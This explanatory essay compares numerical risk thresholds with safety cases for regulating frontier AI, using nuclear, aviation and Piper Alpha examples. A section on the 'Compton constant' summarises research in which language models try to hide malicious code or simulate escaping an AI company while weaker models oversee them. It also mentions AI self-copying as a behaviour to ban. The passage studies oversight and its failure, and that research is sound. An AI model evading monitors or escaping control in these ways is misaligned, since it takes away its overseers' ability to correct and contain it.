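# Regulating frontier AI: numerical risk targets or demonstrated understanding of hazards

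## Two ways to ask whether a system is safe enough

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems that companies build on them. Governments and researchers worry that these models could help people attack critical infrastructure or make biological weapons, and some worry that a model could one day escape human control. The developer, the company that trains a model, has to judge whether it is safe enough to release. Operators of nuclear reactors, airliners and oil platforms have made the same kind of judgement for decades, and their regulators have wanted proof. Some regulators ask for a calculated probability of disaster below a set figure, while others ask for a reasoned demonstration that the operator understands and controls the dangers. Lawmakers writing rules for frontier AI could demand either or both, and people who study the question disagree about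 which should carry more weight.

### Hazards, risks and rules

Safety regulators distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which mean much the same thing in ordinary speech. *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), defines a hazard as something with the potential to cause harm and a risk as the chance of that harm arising. A tank of chlorine is a hazard wherever it stands, and the risk depends on how likely it is to leak. Many definitions of risk also include how bad the outcome would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of likelihood and severity, so a tank beside a school carries more risk than the same tank in a desert.

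A failure rate is a count of failures over a defined interval, and rates that use different intervals must be converted before they can be compared. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation rule under which a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Nuclear regulators count in reactor-years, each equal to one reactor running for one year. An aircraft that flew non-stop for a year at the aviation limit would have about one chance in 114,000 of suffering that failure.

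Regulators also differ in what they tell an operator to do. Prescriptive regulators specify the equipment, designs or procedures the operator must use, such as two cooling pumps of a given size, tested every month. Goal-setting regulators specify the outcome, such as keeping the core cool, and leave the operator to show how it will achieve it. ONR describes its regime as goal-setting, and points out that when a regulator writes design rules, it takes some of the responsibility for safety away from the operator.

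A regulator can state a safety goal as a probability. In 1983 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the objective that a large-scale core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts, should normally be less likely than one in 10,000 per year of reactor operation. This wording is from the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. A hundred reactors exactly at that limit would average one core melt per century. A regulator can also pursue the same goal by requiring a demonstration that identifies every way the core could overheat and shows why it won't.

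### Multiplying out an accident

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate whether a plant meets a target like that, because they can't wait 10,000 years and count accidents. The method calculates the chance of an accident from the chances of the smaller events that lead to it. NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* reduces the method to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences?

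Here is a toy version, with invented numbers. A reactor needs electricity to cool its core. It loses its outside power supply once every ten years, a frequency of 0.1 per year; this is the initiating event. Two safeguards stand ready. A diesel generator should start, and if it doesn't, a battery-driven pump should take over. Each one fails 1 time in 100. An event tree follows every branch from the initiating event to its end:

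| Generator | Battery pump | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Safe | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 |
| Fails | Works | Safe | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00099 |
| Fails | Fails | Core melts | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 |

The plant melts down once in 100,000 years, a tenth as often as the NRC's figure. A real assessment covers many initiating events, and the analyst adds up the frequencies of all the branches that end in a melted core. The failure rates come from separate diagrams called fault trees, which trace how each safeguard could break down.

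The multiplication in the last row hides an assumption, though. It treats the two failures as independent, like two coin flips. Now suppose that the generator and the battery pump stand in the same basement, and that in 1 of every 1,000 power losses the storm that cut the power also floods the basement and drowns both. Keep everything else as it was, so that each safeguard still fails 1 time in 100 overall, floods included. Outside the floods, each then fails about 9 times in 1,000, and the sum becomes:

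0.1 × (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009²) ≈ 0.00011 per year

That is one meltdown in roughly 9,250 years. The risk has gone up elevenfold and the plant now misses the target, even though the failure rate of each safeguard hasn't changed.

Engineers call this a common cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can undo the benefit of having a backup. *On the definition of common-cause failures* reports that they are major contributors to the risk of nuclear power, based on both industry experience and risk assessments.

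The NRC notes that risk analysts pay particular attention to anything that can knock out several components at once. But the flood's probability is also the hardest number in the calculation to estimate. Technicians can start a generator a few hundred times and count the failures, but a flood that disables both safeguards may never have happened at this site. And if the analyst never thinks of the flood, the calculation still produces one in 100,000, with no sign that anything is missing. The NRC warns against reducing the results to a single number. A proper assessment gives a range of values for each outcome to reflect what the analysts don't know.

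### Arguing that a system is safe

Regulators who want a demonstration usually ask for a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines one as an organised argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The developer or operator writes it, someone independent reviews it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, perhaps a company board or a regulator. The reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The developer or operator has to explain why the evidence shows that the system is safe enough, so test results or a checklist of good practices don't qualify on their own.

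For the toy reactor, the operator might claim that no single event can disable both the generator and the battery pump, and submit site drawings, flood maps and maintenance records as evidence. A sceptical reviewer would notice the shared basement in the drawings and reject the claim. The operator could then move the generator uphill, and nobody would need to settle whether the flood comes once in 1,000 power losses or once in 5,000.

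This only works if the reviewer notices the basement, and someone has to think of the flood under either approach. The approaches differ in what the operator must produce, and therefore in where a reviewer will look for mistakes. Safety cases often contain probability calculations too, but ONR's *Safety cases*, a June 2026 guide for its inspectors, lists "over-reliance on probabilistic arguments" as a symptom of an operator trying to make up for weak engineering evidence.

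### An AI model and a power grid

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software, and a regulator worries that it might help an attacker disable a power grid.

A regulator that wants a number must first set a target. Koessler and colleagues suggest a general form, in which the likelihood of criminals using the system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. The developer then has to estimate that rise. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) shows what the estimate might look like. It models nine kinds of cyberattack, including one on the disruption of infrastructure, and splits each into four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the likelihood that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success does. It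 estimates each factor first for a world with little or no AI, then for attackers with AI help.

With invented numbers, the grid calculation might run as follows:

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups attacking grids | 10 | 15 |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 4 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.02 | 0.12 |
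| Expected damage at $1 billion per attack | $20 million a year | $120 million a year |

The values in the first three rows at most double, but the expected damage grows sixfold, from one blackout in 50 years to one in about eight years. The developer would have to submit this table, the evidence for each entry, and an honest account of how uncertain each one is.

The difficult part is getting evidence for the estimates. Murray and colleagues tied theirs to AI models' scores on two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. For one of the nine attack types, they asked nine cybersecurity experts what a given score would mean for each factor. They also experimented with using language models as simulated experts to produce estimates at scale. The human experts' answers varied much more for open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. Murray and colleagues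 advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

If the regulator wants a demonstration instead, the developer could start from the template in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). The template uses a very similar example, in which a model helps someone without technical skills find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer breaks this claim down into specific routes to harm, starting with the ones that demand the least skill, on the reasoning that a model too weak to help there is unlikely to help with anything harder. For each route, the developer picks test tasks that stand in for the real attack, runs the model on them, and compares the results with what a more skilled human could do.

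The developer would submit its full reasoning along with the test results. It would explain why it believes the tests resemble real attacks, and how it plans to monitor for new kinds of attack after release and revise the case if they appear. It would also list what the template calls defeaters, which are specific reasons the argument might be wrong. For example, the tests might leave out the specialised control software that runs a grid.

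This template works only for a model that fails the tests. Developers commonly argued this way in 2024, when they largely relied on their models being too weak to do serious harm. If a model passes, its developer would have to argue that safeguards block the misuse, or that the model reliably behaves well despite having the ability, and both are harder to show.

This second submission contains many numbers, but no probability of a blackout. Goemans and colleagues deliberately left it out because they thought nobody could yet evaluate such a figure reliably, and that connecting test scores to a probability would suggest more rigour than exists. Nuclear regulators have been similarly cautious about deliberate harm. ONR does not apply its risk framework to security because an "intelligent adversary" plans and acts deliberately, in a way that doesn't suit numerical estimation. The NRC left sabotage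 out of its 1983 safety goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. So the power grid is a hard case for a probability target, even by the standards of the industry that did the most to develop such targets. Accidents might be a fairer test, because nobody is trying to cause the harm.

### Other numbers in AI rules

AI rules and company policies already contain many figures, but most of them are not risk targets.

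| Type of threshold | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10²⁵ operations used in training | What the model can do |
| Capability | Matches a human apprentice on a set of hacking tasks | Whether anyone will use the ability, and whether defences will hold |
| Severity | An event that kills 1,000 people | How likely the event is |
| Probability | Less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people | How far to trust the estimate |

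The compute figure comes from the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations (ten trillion trillion), and places extra duties on its developer. Koessler and colleagues regard training compute as a very imperfect stand-in for risk, useful mainly as a first filter because it is easy to measure. Capability thresholds are a closer stand-in. Developers mostly use these in their own safety policies, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Confusingly, in 2023 OpenAI called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds", although it had defined them by what a model could do rather than by how likely harm was.

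Severity figures are probably the easiest to misread, because numbers of deaths or dollars sound like measures of risk. Buhl and colleagues describe catastrophic risks as those of extremely large-scale harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These figures identify which events a developer should worry about but don't limit how probable those events may be, so a rule that specified only severity would not contain a numerical risk target.

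### Which demand decides

Hardly anyone uses either approach alone. ONR has nine numerical targets for nuclear sites, but apart from some legal limits on radiation doses, they are guidance for its inspectors. The binding duty is to reduce risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The NRC dropped its core-melt figure from its final 1986 policy, then restored it in 1990 as a "very useful" benchmark, while ruling that the uncertainties were still too large for such numbers to serve as licensing standards. A safety case can also include a numerical target. In a sample AI safety case, Buhl and colleagues set the 1 in 10 million figure from the table above as the objective, so the developer must build an argument whose conclusion is a probability.

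The dispute is therefore about which demand should take precedence when the two conflict. The toy reactor misses its target by about 8 percent. If the numerical target takes precedence, the operator can either move the generator out of the basement or revise the flood estimate. Changing that estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,200 is enough to pass without changing the plant. Koessler and colleagues list this incentive to produce artificially low estimates among the main objections to risk thresholds. If demonstrated understanding takes precedence, an inspector can insist on moving the generator whatever the calculated risk. However, the operator then has no fixed standard to meet, and the outcome depends on the inspector's competence and firmness.

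## The case for numerical targets

Supporters of numerical targets want someone to decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone sees the results, so that safety doesn't depend on what satisfies a particular inspector. Koessler and colleagues make this case for AI in detail, drawing on industries such as aviation, nuclear power and shipping.

### Settling the limit first

Suppose a developer has spent $2 billion on training a model, and its risk team then estimates a 1 in 5,000 chance per year that the model will help someone kill 1,000 people. If nobody decided beforehand how much risk is acceptable, the people deciding now have a strong financial reason to accept this estimate. They can point to the model's benefits, or to a rival that is about to release something similar. They could make the same arguments if the estimate were 1 in 500.

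Koessler and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and argue that a limit set in advance can prevent it. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the model exceeds it, and the developer has to add safeguards and estimate the risk again. The developer can still bias the estimate, as the reactor operator could bias its flood estimate, but an outsider can check an estimate against evidence. That is hard to do with an executive's feeling that a risk is worth taking. Koessler and colleagues also suggest splitting the calculation among separate assessors so that no single person can bias the total. For a biological attack, one assessor would estimate how much the model helps with acquiring a pathogen, another how much the model helps with releasing it, and so on.

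A limit also connects the estimate to a decision. If no result counts as a failure, a company can commission a risk assessment, file it and release the model whatever the assessment found. Exceeding a limit has a consequence, which might be a ban on the release or something milder, such as requiring the company to notify its board or run another round of tests.

Numerical risk estimates also help developers decide where to direct their effort. A developer might have one capability threshold for hacking and another for biology without knowing whether the two represent the same amount of danger. Suppose a model at the hacking threshold would cause one expected death a year, and a model at the biology threshold would cause a hundred. Moving staff from hacking to biology would then probably save lives at no extra cost, but nobody can see this until someone puts both risks in the same units. Koessler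 and colleagues concede that the estimates alone would be enough for this, without any limit attached, so the argument directly supports measuring risk and only indirectly supports targets.

The main argument for numerical targets is that they protect people outside the company. A company bears only a small part of the damage when its model helps someone black out a city, so it will tend to accept too much risk. Capability thresholds don't fix this, because they are proxies for harm and may be badly chosen. A developer could restrict a harmless skill while overlooking a dangerous one. A limit on deaths or economic damage applies directly to the harms outsiders care about.

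Finally, a regulator that sets a limit on harm doesn't have to choose the safeguards. AI changes quickly, and a rule that specified today's safeguards could oblige developers to keep using them after better ones exist. Under a numerical limit, a developer that finds a cheaper way to reduce risk can adopt it and keep the savings. But any goal-setting regulation gives developers this freedom, including regulation based on safety cases, so the argument counts against prescriptive rules and does little to favour a number over a reasoned demonstration. To enforce a numerical limit, the regulator also needs enough expertise to check the developer's estimates, and it may have to produce its own.

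### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators also wanted calculations because aircraft had become too complicated to assess without them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners in the United States. In *AC 25.1309-1* (1982), an early guide to analysing system failures, the agency explained that growing complexity made it difficult to judge the effects of some failures responsibly from conventional analysis, tests and historical data.

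The limit that the industry settled on, one in a billion per flight hour, looks like a number somebody picked for being impressively small. In fact it has a derivation, which the International Federation of Airworthiness gives in a few steps:

1. Airliners were having about 40 accidents per 10 million flight hours.
2. Failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them, or 4 per 10 million hours.
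3. New aircraft ought to do better than old ones, so the objective became fewer than 1 such accident per 10 million hours.
4. A large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could kill people, such as the loss of all hydraulic power. Sharing the allowance equally gives each one 1 in 10 million divided by 100, or 1 in a billion per hour.

Another common account starts from a lower accident rate, about one serious accident per million flight hours. A tenth of that is already 1 in 10 million, the same figure the other account reaches, so on this account the target only stopped new designs from being worse than the existing fleet.

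The sum is easy to check by working backwards. According to MathPages, a mathematics website, a system exactly at the limit has a 1 in 100 chance of failing catastrophically during 10 million flight hours, so a hundred such systems would cause about one accident in that time. The limit applies to the average over the whole flight, so a system that is dangerous only during the first half hour of a ten-hour flight may have a failure rate 20 times the limit for that half hour and still pass.

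The weak point is the figure of 100, which was assumed rather than counted. An aircraft with 1,000 potentially fatal failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, would have one system-related accident per million hours, ten times the original objective. But a critic can find that assumption, replace it and work out what changes, which is a large part of the appeal of numerical targets. It is easier for two engineers to settle a disagreement about the number of failure conditions, which they can count, than one about whether an aircraft is "safe".

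The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) exempts cabin evacuation equipment from numerical targets, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate a probability. Manufacturers must instead include particular design features or demonstrate that the equipment is reliable.

Regulators can also combine separate risk limits into one. Koessler and colleagues describe how US rules for rocket launches used to limit the risk from explosive debris, toxic release and blast to 30 in a million each. The regulator later replaced these limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000, which is about the same total, and launch companies could then accept more risk from one hazard if they reduced the risk from another.

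### A tenth of one percent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its 1986 safety goals on the risks that people living near a reactor already face. Their chance of dying promptly in a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of their chance of dying in all other accidents, and their chance of a fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of their chance of dying of cancer from all other causes.

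Each year, Americans at the time had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident and a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying of cancer. The health goals in the table below are 0.1 percent of each risk.

| Cause of death | Background risk per year | Health goal (0.1%) | Plant event and benchmark frequency | Goal holds if the event kills a given neighbour less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 5 in 10,000 | 5 in 10 million | Large early release of radiation: 1 in 100,000 | 5% of the time |
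| Cancer | 2 in 1,000 | 2 in a million | Core melt: 1 in 10,000 | 2% of the time |

The last two columns convert the health goals into accident frequencies, which are easier to calculate. A neighbour's chance of dying depends on the wind, the evacuation and much else, while the frequency of core melts depends mostly on the plant. A person's risk from an event is its frequency multiplied by the chance that it kills them. If a core melt happens once in 10,000 years and has a 2 percent chance of giving a particular neighbour a fatal cancer, that neighbour's risk is 0.0001 × 0.02, or 2 in a million, which is exactly the goal. NRC staff concluded from detailed studies of existing plants that the real percentages were lower than those in the table, so the two frequencies could stand in for the health goals.

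Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* lists a stricter US figure for large releases, one in a million per reactor-year, which the NRC had also proposed in 1986. At that frequency, a plant would still meet the health goal even if half of all large releases killed a given neighbour, so the figure is much stricter than the 0.1 percent rule requires.

The nuclear derivation has a political advantage over the aviation one. People who know nothing about reactor engineering can understand the claim that living near a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to their other risks, and can object that this is too much. Koessler and colleagues note that the NRC consulted the public on its goals and compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor for generating electricity.

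### Comparing one industry with another

When regulators state their limits as numbers, anyone can compare them. Behrens and Özcan report that France sets its limit for reactor failure at 1 in 100,000 per year, ten times stricter than the American figure. No one could make so precise a comparison by reading a French safety case alongside an American one.

Regulators borrow risk standards from each other. Koessler and colleagues found that many of them use the same limit for the risk to any one person, a 1 in a million chance of death per year. Maritime regulators took the ratio of deaths to economic benefit in aviation, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied it to ships. They chose aviation for its good statistics and excellent safety record. This method would be hard to apply to AI, because much of the benefit may come from scientific discoveries that never appear in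 a developer's revenue.

Comparing numerical limits can reveal embarrassing inconsistencies. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. The acceptable frequency ranged from 1 in a million per year, in a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion per year, in a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. The Swiss limit is 100,000 times stricter, a difference that is hard to justify. Limits can be inconsistent even when they are written as numbers, but without the numbers, few people would have known about this gap and nobody could have said how large it was.

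### When everyone is at risk at once

Most of these limits cap the risk to each person, which works because ordinary accidents are scattered. If eight billion people each face an independent 1 in a million chance of death per year, about 8,000 will die each year. That is terrible for their families, but society carries on, investigates the deaths and tries to prevent more.

If a single event that would kill everybody had a 1 in a million chance of happening each year, each person's risk would be the same as before, and so would the average number of deaths. The difference is that all the deaths would come at once. Any limit on individual risk that allows one of these cases also allows the other. The 1986 nuclear goals have the same flaw. A reactor with a 5 in 10 million chance per year of destroying all human life would meet the goal for prompt deaths, because it would add only 0.1 percent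 to each neighbour's background risk.

Regulators therefore often set a separate limit for "societal risk", meaning the risk that one event kills a group of people. They commonly draw this limit on a frequency-fatality diagram, or F–N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. The curve an operator calculates for its plant must stay below the regulator's limit line.

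The slope of that line depends on how much worse the regulator considers one big accident than several small ones. A regulator might tolerate an accident that kills 10 or more people once in 10,000 years. On a neutral line, an accident that kills 1,000 or more, a hundred times as many, must be a hundred times rarer, or once in a million years. A regulator that considers large disasters worse than the sum of their deaths can draw a steeper line and require the same accident to be 10,000 times rarer, or once in 100 million years.

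There is a good argument for using the steeper line for extinction. After an accident that kills ten people, others can treat the injured and fix the fault, but extinction would leave nobody to learn from it and no later generations. Koessler and colleagues list the value of future generations among the judgements that make it hard to agree on an acceptable level of risk.

### A limit on extinction

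Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has argued for years that developers should have to prove their systems safe. He told the US Senate in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) that nuclear power, aviation and medicines already work this way. He also admitted that "safe" was too poorly defined to be a requirement, and proposed banning specific behaviours in the meantime, such as an AI system copying itself onto other computers. In an interview for Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he said that "safe" is fairly easy to define for an aircraft but hard to define for AI.

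One approach is to set a numerical limit on risk. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, quotes Russell asking companies for proof that they can cut the annual risk of losing control of AI to "one in a hundred million, in line with nuclear reactor requirements". He complained that companies instead admit to risks of one in ten, one in five or even one in three, and that they can neither justify nor improve those figures.

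Russell explained his reasoning in a newspaper interview with Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. He argued that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million per year, then an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies that he puts their risk at about 1 in 1,000 per year.

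To see what such limits mean, multiply each one by the world's population of about eight billion.

| Annual chance of extinction | Where the figure comes from | Expected deaths per year | Chance over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | Russell's stricter limit | 8 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 100 million | Russell's looser limit | 80 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | Common limit on the risk to one person | 8,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
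| 1 in 10,000 | NRC benchmark for a core melt | 800,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100 | Hubinger's estimate, spread evenly over ten years | 80 million | About 63% |

The last row is an estimate of the actual danger, whereas the others are limits. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. This is a personal judgement rather than the output of a calculation, but it would have to be a million times too high for the risk to meet Russell's looser limit.

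The same arithmetic makes small reductions in risk look very valuable. Gowers (2026) points out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, they would save more than eight million lives on average.

Russell's comparison with nuclear power is weak support for a limit of 1 in 100 million. The NRC's benchmark for a core melt is 1 in 10,000 per year, a thousand times looser than the 1 in 10 million he starts from. Tightening the NRC's figure by the same 10 to 100 times would give a limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. He also doesn't explain how he derived the tightening. Extinction would kill vastly more people than a meltdown, so even a factor of 100 seems far too small.

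Compared with limits based on F–N curves, however, Russell's demand is not extreme. The British transport limit rules out an accident killing 1,000 people if its frequency is above 1 in 10,000 per year. Extinction would kill eight million times as many. Extending the limit along a neutral line gives 1 in 80 billion per year, 800 times stricter than Russell's looser figure, and a steeper line would make it stricter still. Nobody designed these lines to extend that far, though, and a society might accept more risk from AI than from a chemical tanker if it expects more benefit from AI.

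A regulator would also have to decide what the limit covers. Cumming describes an index that assessed eight AI companies. If each of them may run a 1 in 100 million risk, the total is 1 in 12.5 million, or 640 expected deaths per year. The regulator could avoid this by fixing the total first and then dividing it among the companies, as in the aviation method. For harms that already happen without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase that the AI causes. They warn that the baseline needs care, because if a developer may include its competitors' future models in it, each company could behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will too.

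### Calculating the chance of losing control

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants developers to calculate the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat before they build it. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that his own calculation put the probability at 90 percent.

The precedent he has in mind is from 1945. Before the first nuclear test, physicists worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he had set a limit on that risk, but accounts of it differ. Discover Magazine's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Buck's article, in which he would have stopped if the chance were more than about three in a million. Scientific American's *Bethe,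 Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports that he approved the test at a chance of slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of the other figure. With today's population, three in a million would mean 24,000 expected deaths, so Compton's limit was far looser than Russell's.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek, Tegmark and a colleague (2025) define the "Compton constant", named after the physicist Arthur Compton, as the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control. To begin estimating it, they had language models play four oversight games. In each game, one model tried to get away with something, such as hiding malicious code in a program, and another, usually weaker, model tried to stop it. They scored the players with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and worked out how the overseer's chance of winning changes as the gap in general ability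 grows. They then extended the analysis to chains of oversight, where each trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one.

Engels and colleagues estimated that, at a gap of 400 rating points, oversight succeeds 9.4 percent of the time in a simulated escape from an AI company. Their estimate for a debate game was 51.7 percent, but a judge who guesses at random would get about 50. They stress that the games are much simpler than reality, and their work doesn't settle whether anyone can produce a figure good enough to regulate with. Still, it shows what a developer's submission could contain and how far the early results are from one in 100 million.

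They also show why the frequency of the gamble matters. Suppose humanity faces a chance p of permanently losing control each time it relies on such a chain of oversight, and does so at regular intervals τ. The chance of still being in control after time t is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

With one attempt per year and p at 10 percent, the chance of remaining in control falls to half after about six and a half years. At 1 percent this takes 69 years, and at one in 100 million it takes 69 million years. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, as the first toy reactor calculation did for its safeguards. If the attempts share a hidden flaw, the true figure could be quite different.

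### Who picks the number

These calculations cannot determine how much risk a society should accept. Freese (2026) objects in *The Threshold Problem* that thresholds hide this by making a political decision look like an engineering one. Someone has to decide who benefits, who suffers if things go wrong, and whether the trade-off is worth it, and whoever decides may have billions invested in continuing.

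She is right that the choice is political, as it was for the 0.1 percent in the nuclear goals. But Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make this choice implicitly whenever they decide to develop or release a model. Whitworth reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the probability of AI causing catastrophic harm to humanity at 25 percent. A company that builds frontier AI under that belief has accepted its share of the risk, whether or not the figure appears in a policy document. If the limit is published, other people can challenge it. Voters can ask why it is one in a million and not one in a billion, which is harder to evade than a question about whether the company takes safety seriously.

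A regulator can also write some of Freese's concerns about fairness into the limits. Koessler and colleagues mention that US oil and gas facilities face stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

This defence is much weaker if the companies choose the figure themselves. Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, while AI developers largely govern themselves. Russell told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. In *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, Bove (2026) quotes him calling it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies gamble with everyone's lives.

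A national government would still be an odd body to set a limit on the risk of extinction. When the NRC consulted the public about reactors, it asked Americans about plants in America. An American limit on the risk of losing control of AI would also determine how much danger people in India and Brazil face, and they would have no say in it.

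## The case for demonstrated understanding

Supporters of demonstrated understanding think that before anyone can compare a risk with a limit, somebody has to work out how an accident would happen, and that the people who run the plant are in the best position to do it. Britain adopted this view first for its factories and then, after a disaster, for its oil platforms.

### Too much law

In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens reported on workplace safety in Britain. History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens* quotes his complaint that the country had "too much law of the wrong type". It had nine main groups of safety statutes, with nearly 500 sets of detailed regulations under them. Officials needed five years on average to turn a first draft of a regulation into law. One regulation took fifteen years, in which time a factory might have bought a machine and worn it out.

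The committee also thought that such detailed rules made people careless, because employers and workers came to treat safety as the government's job. An employer who had fitted every guard on the list could consider the matter closed, even if his staff had to reach around one of the guards to do their work. Not everyone accepted this diagnosis of "apathy", but the old system was also very hard to enforce. In a House of Lords debate on the report (Hansard, *Safety and Health at Work*), one speaker cited the Chief Inspector of Factories, who had 638 inspectors for 198,000 factories. Each inspector had about 310 factories, and would take well over a year to see them all at a rate of one every working day.

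Parliament responded with the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which gave employers a general duty to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable" and left them to decide how. An employer prosecuted for breaching that duty has to prove that doing more wasn't reasonably practicable, and can't defend itself by saying that nobody told it to take a particular precaution, such as fitting a guard.

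### Piper Alpha

The government still relied on detailed rules offshore. A separate 1971 Act covered offshore installations, and ministers had made regulations under it on matters including construction, operational safety and emergency procedures (Barrell, 1992). Those regulations were in force on 6 July 1988, when Piper Alpha, a large oil and gas platform in the North Sea, exploded. The disaster killed 167 people, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

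The inquiry believed, according to Hansard (1990), that the Piper Alpha disaster began when night staff tried to restart a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The platform had a "permit-to-work" system to prevent this mistake, in which the maintenance crew fills in a form and nobody starts the machine until the crew signs it off. The day shift had filled in its form, but the night staff who needed to know were never told. The fire then burst the pipelines that connected Piper Alpha to other platforms, and the gas in them fed the flames.

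Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, had expected it to be "concerned with hardware". In a 2013 account quoted in Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years*, he said he quickly realised that the real subject was "the management of safety". An inspector who visited the week before could have ticked off the pump, the safety valve and the permit forms without learning whether the night shift read the forms, or what a big gas fire would do to a platform with more than 200 people on board. There may well have been warning signs, though. In a 2018 speech, Cullen said that when he read reports of major accidents, he was struck by how often such signs had come first.

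The government presented Cullen's 106 recommendations to Parliament in November 1990 and singled out one as a fundamental change (Hansard, 1990). It would require operators to carry out formal, comprehensive safety assessments of their own installations, and the regulator to keep reviewing the resulting safety cases. Safety cases predate Cullen's recommendations. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry.

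One reason to have the operator make the safety argument is that no two platforms are alike, and the operator has the drawings and the staff who know which procedures people really follow. The other reason is that whoever writes the argument has to understand the platform. An operator can obey a rule about blast walls without asking where a blast might come from, but it has to ask in order to explain why its crew would survive one. Cullen also wanted operators to describe how they managed safety, including their objectives and how they would meet them, so that a failed shift handover would count as a safety problem just as a broken valve would.

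### When nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that accidents in complex systems often come from unsafe interactions between parts that all work as their designers intended, which helps to explain why checking the parts is not enough.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the jolt of the legs unfolding triggered the sensors meant to detect the ground. The software treated this signal as a landing and switched off the engines about 40 metres up. No component had failed, since the sensors were reacting to a real movement and the software was following its specification. An analyst who multiplied together the failure rates of the legs, the sensors and the computer would therefore have missed this accident.

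Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get. For each command, the analyst asks what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it was dangerous, gave it at the wrong time, or kept it up for too long or not long enough. On Piper Alpha, "start the pump" is a dangerous command when the valve is missing. The analyst would next ask how an operator could believe that the valve was in place, and would identify the shift handover as a hazard without needing a failure rate.

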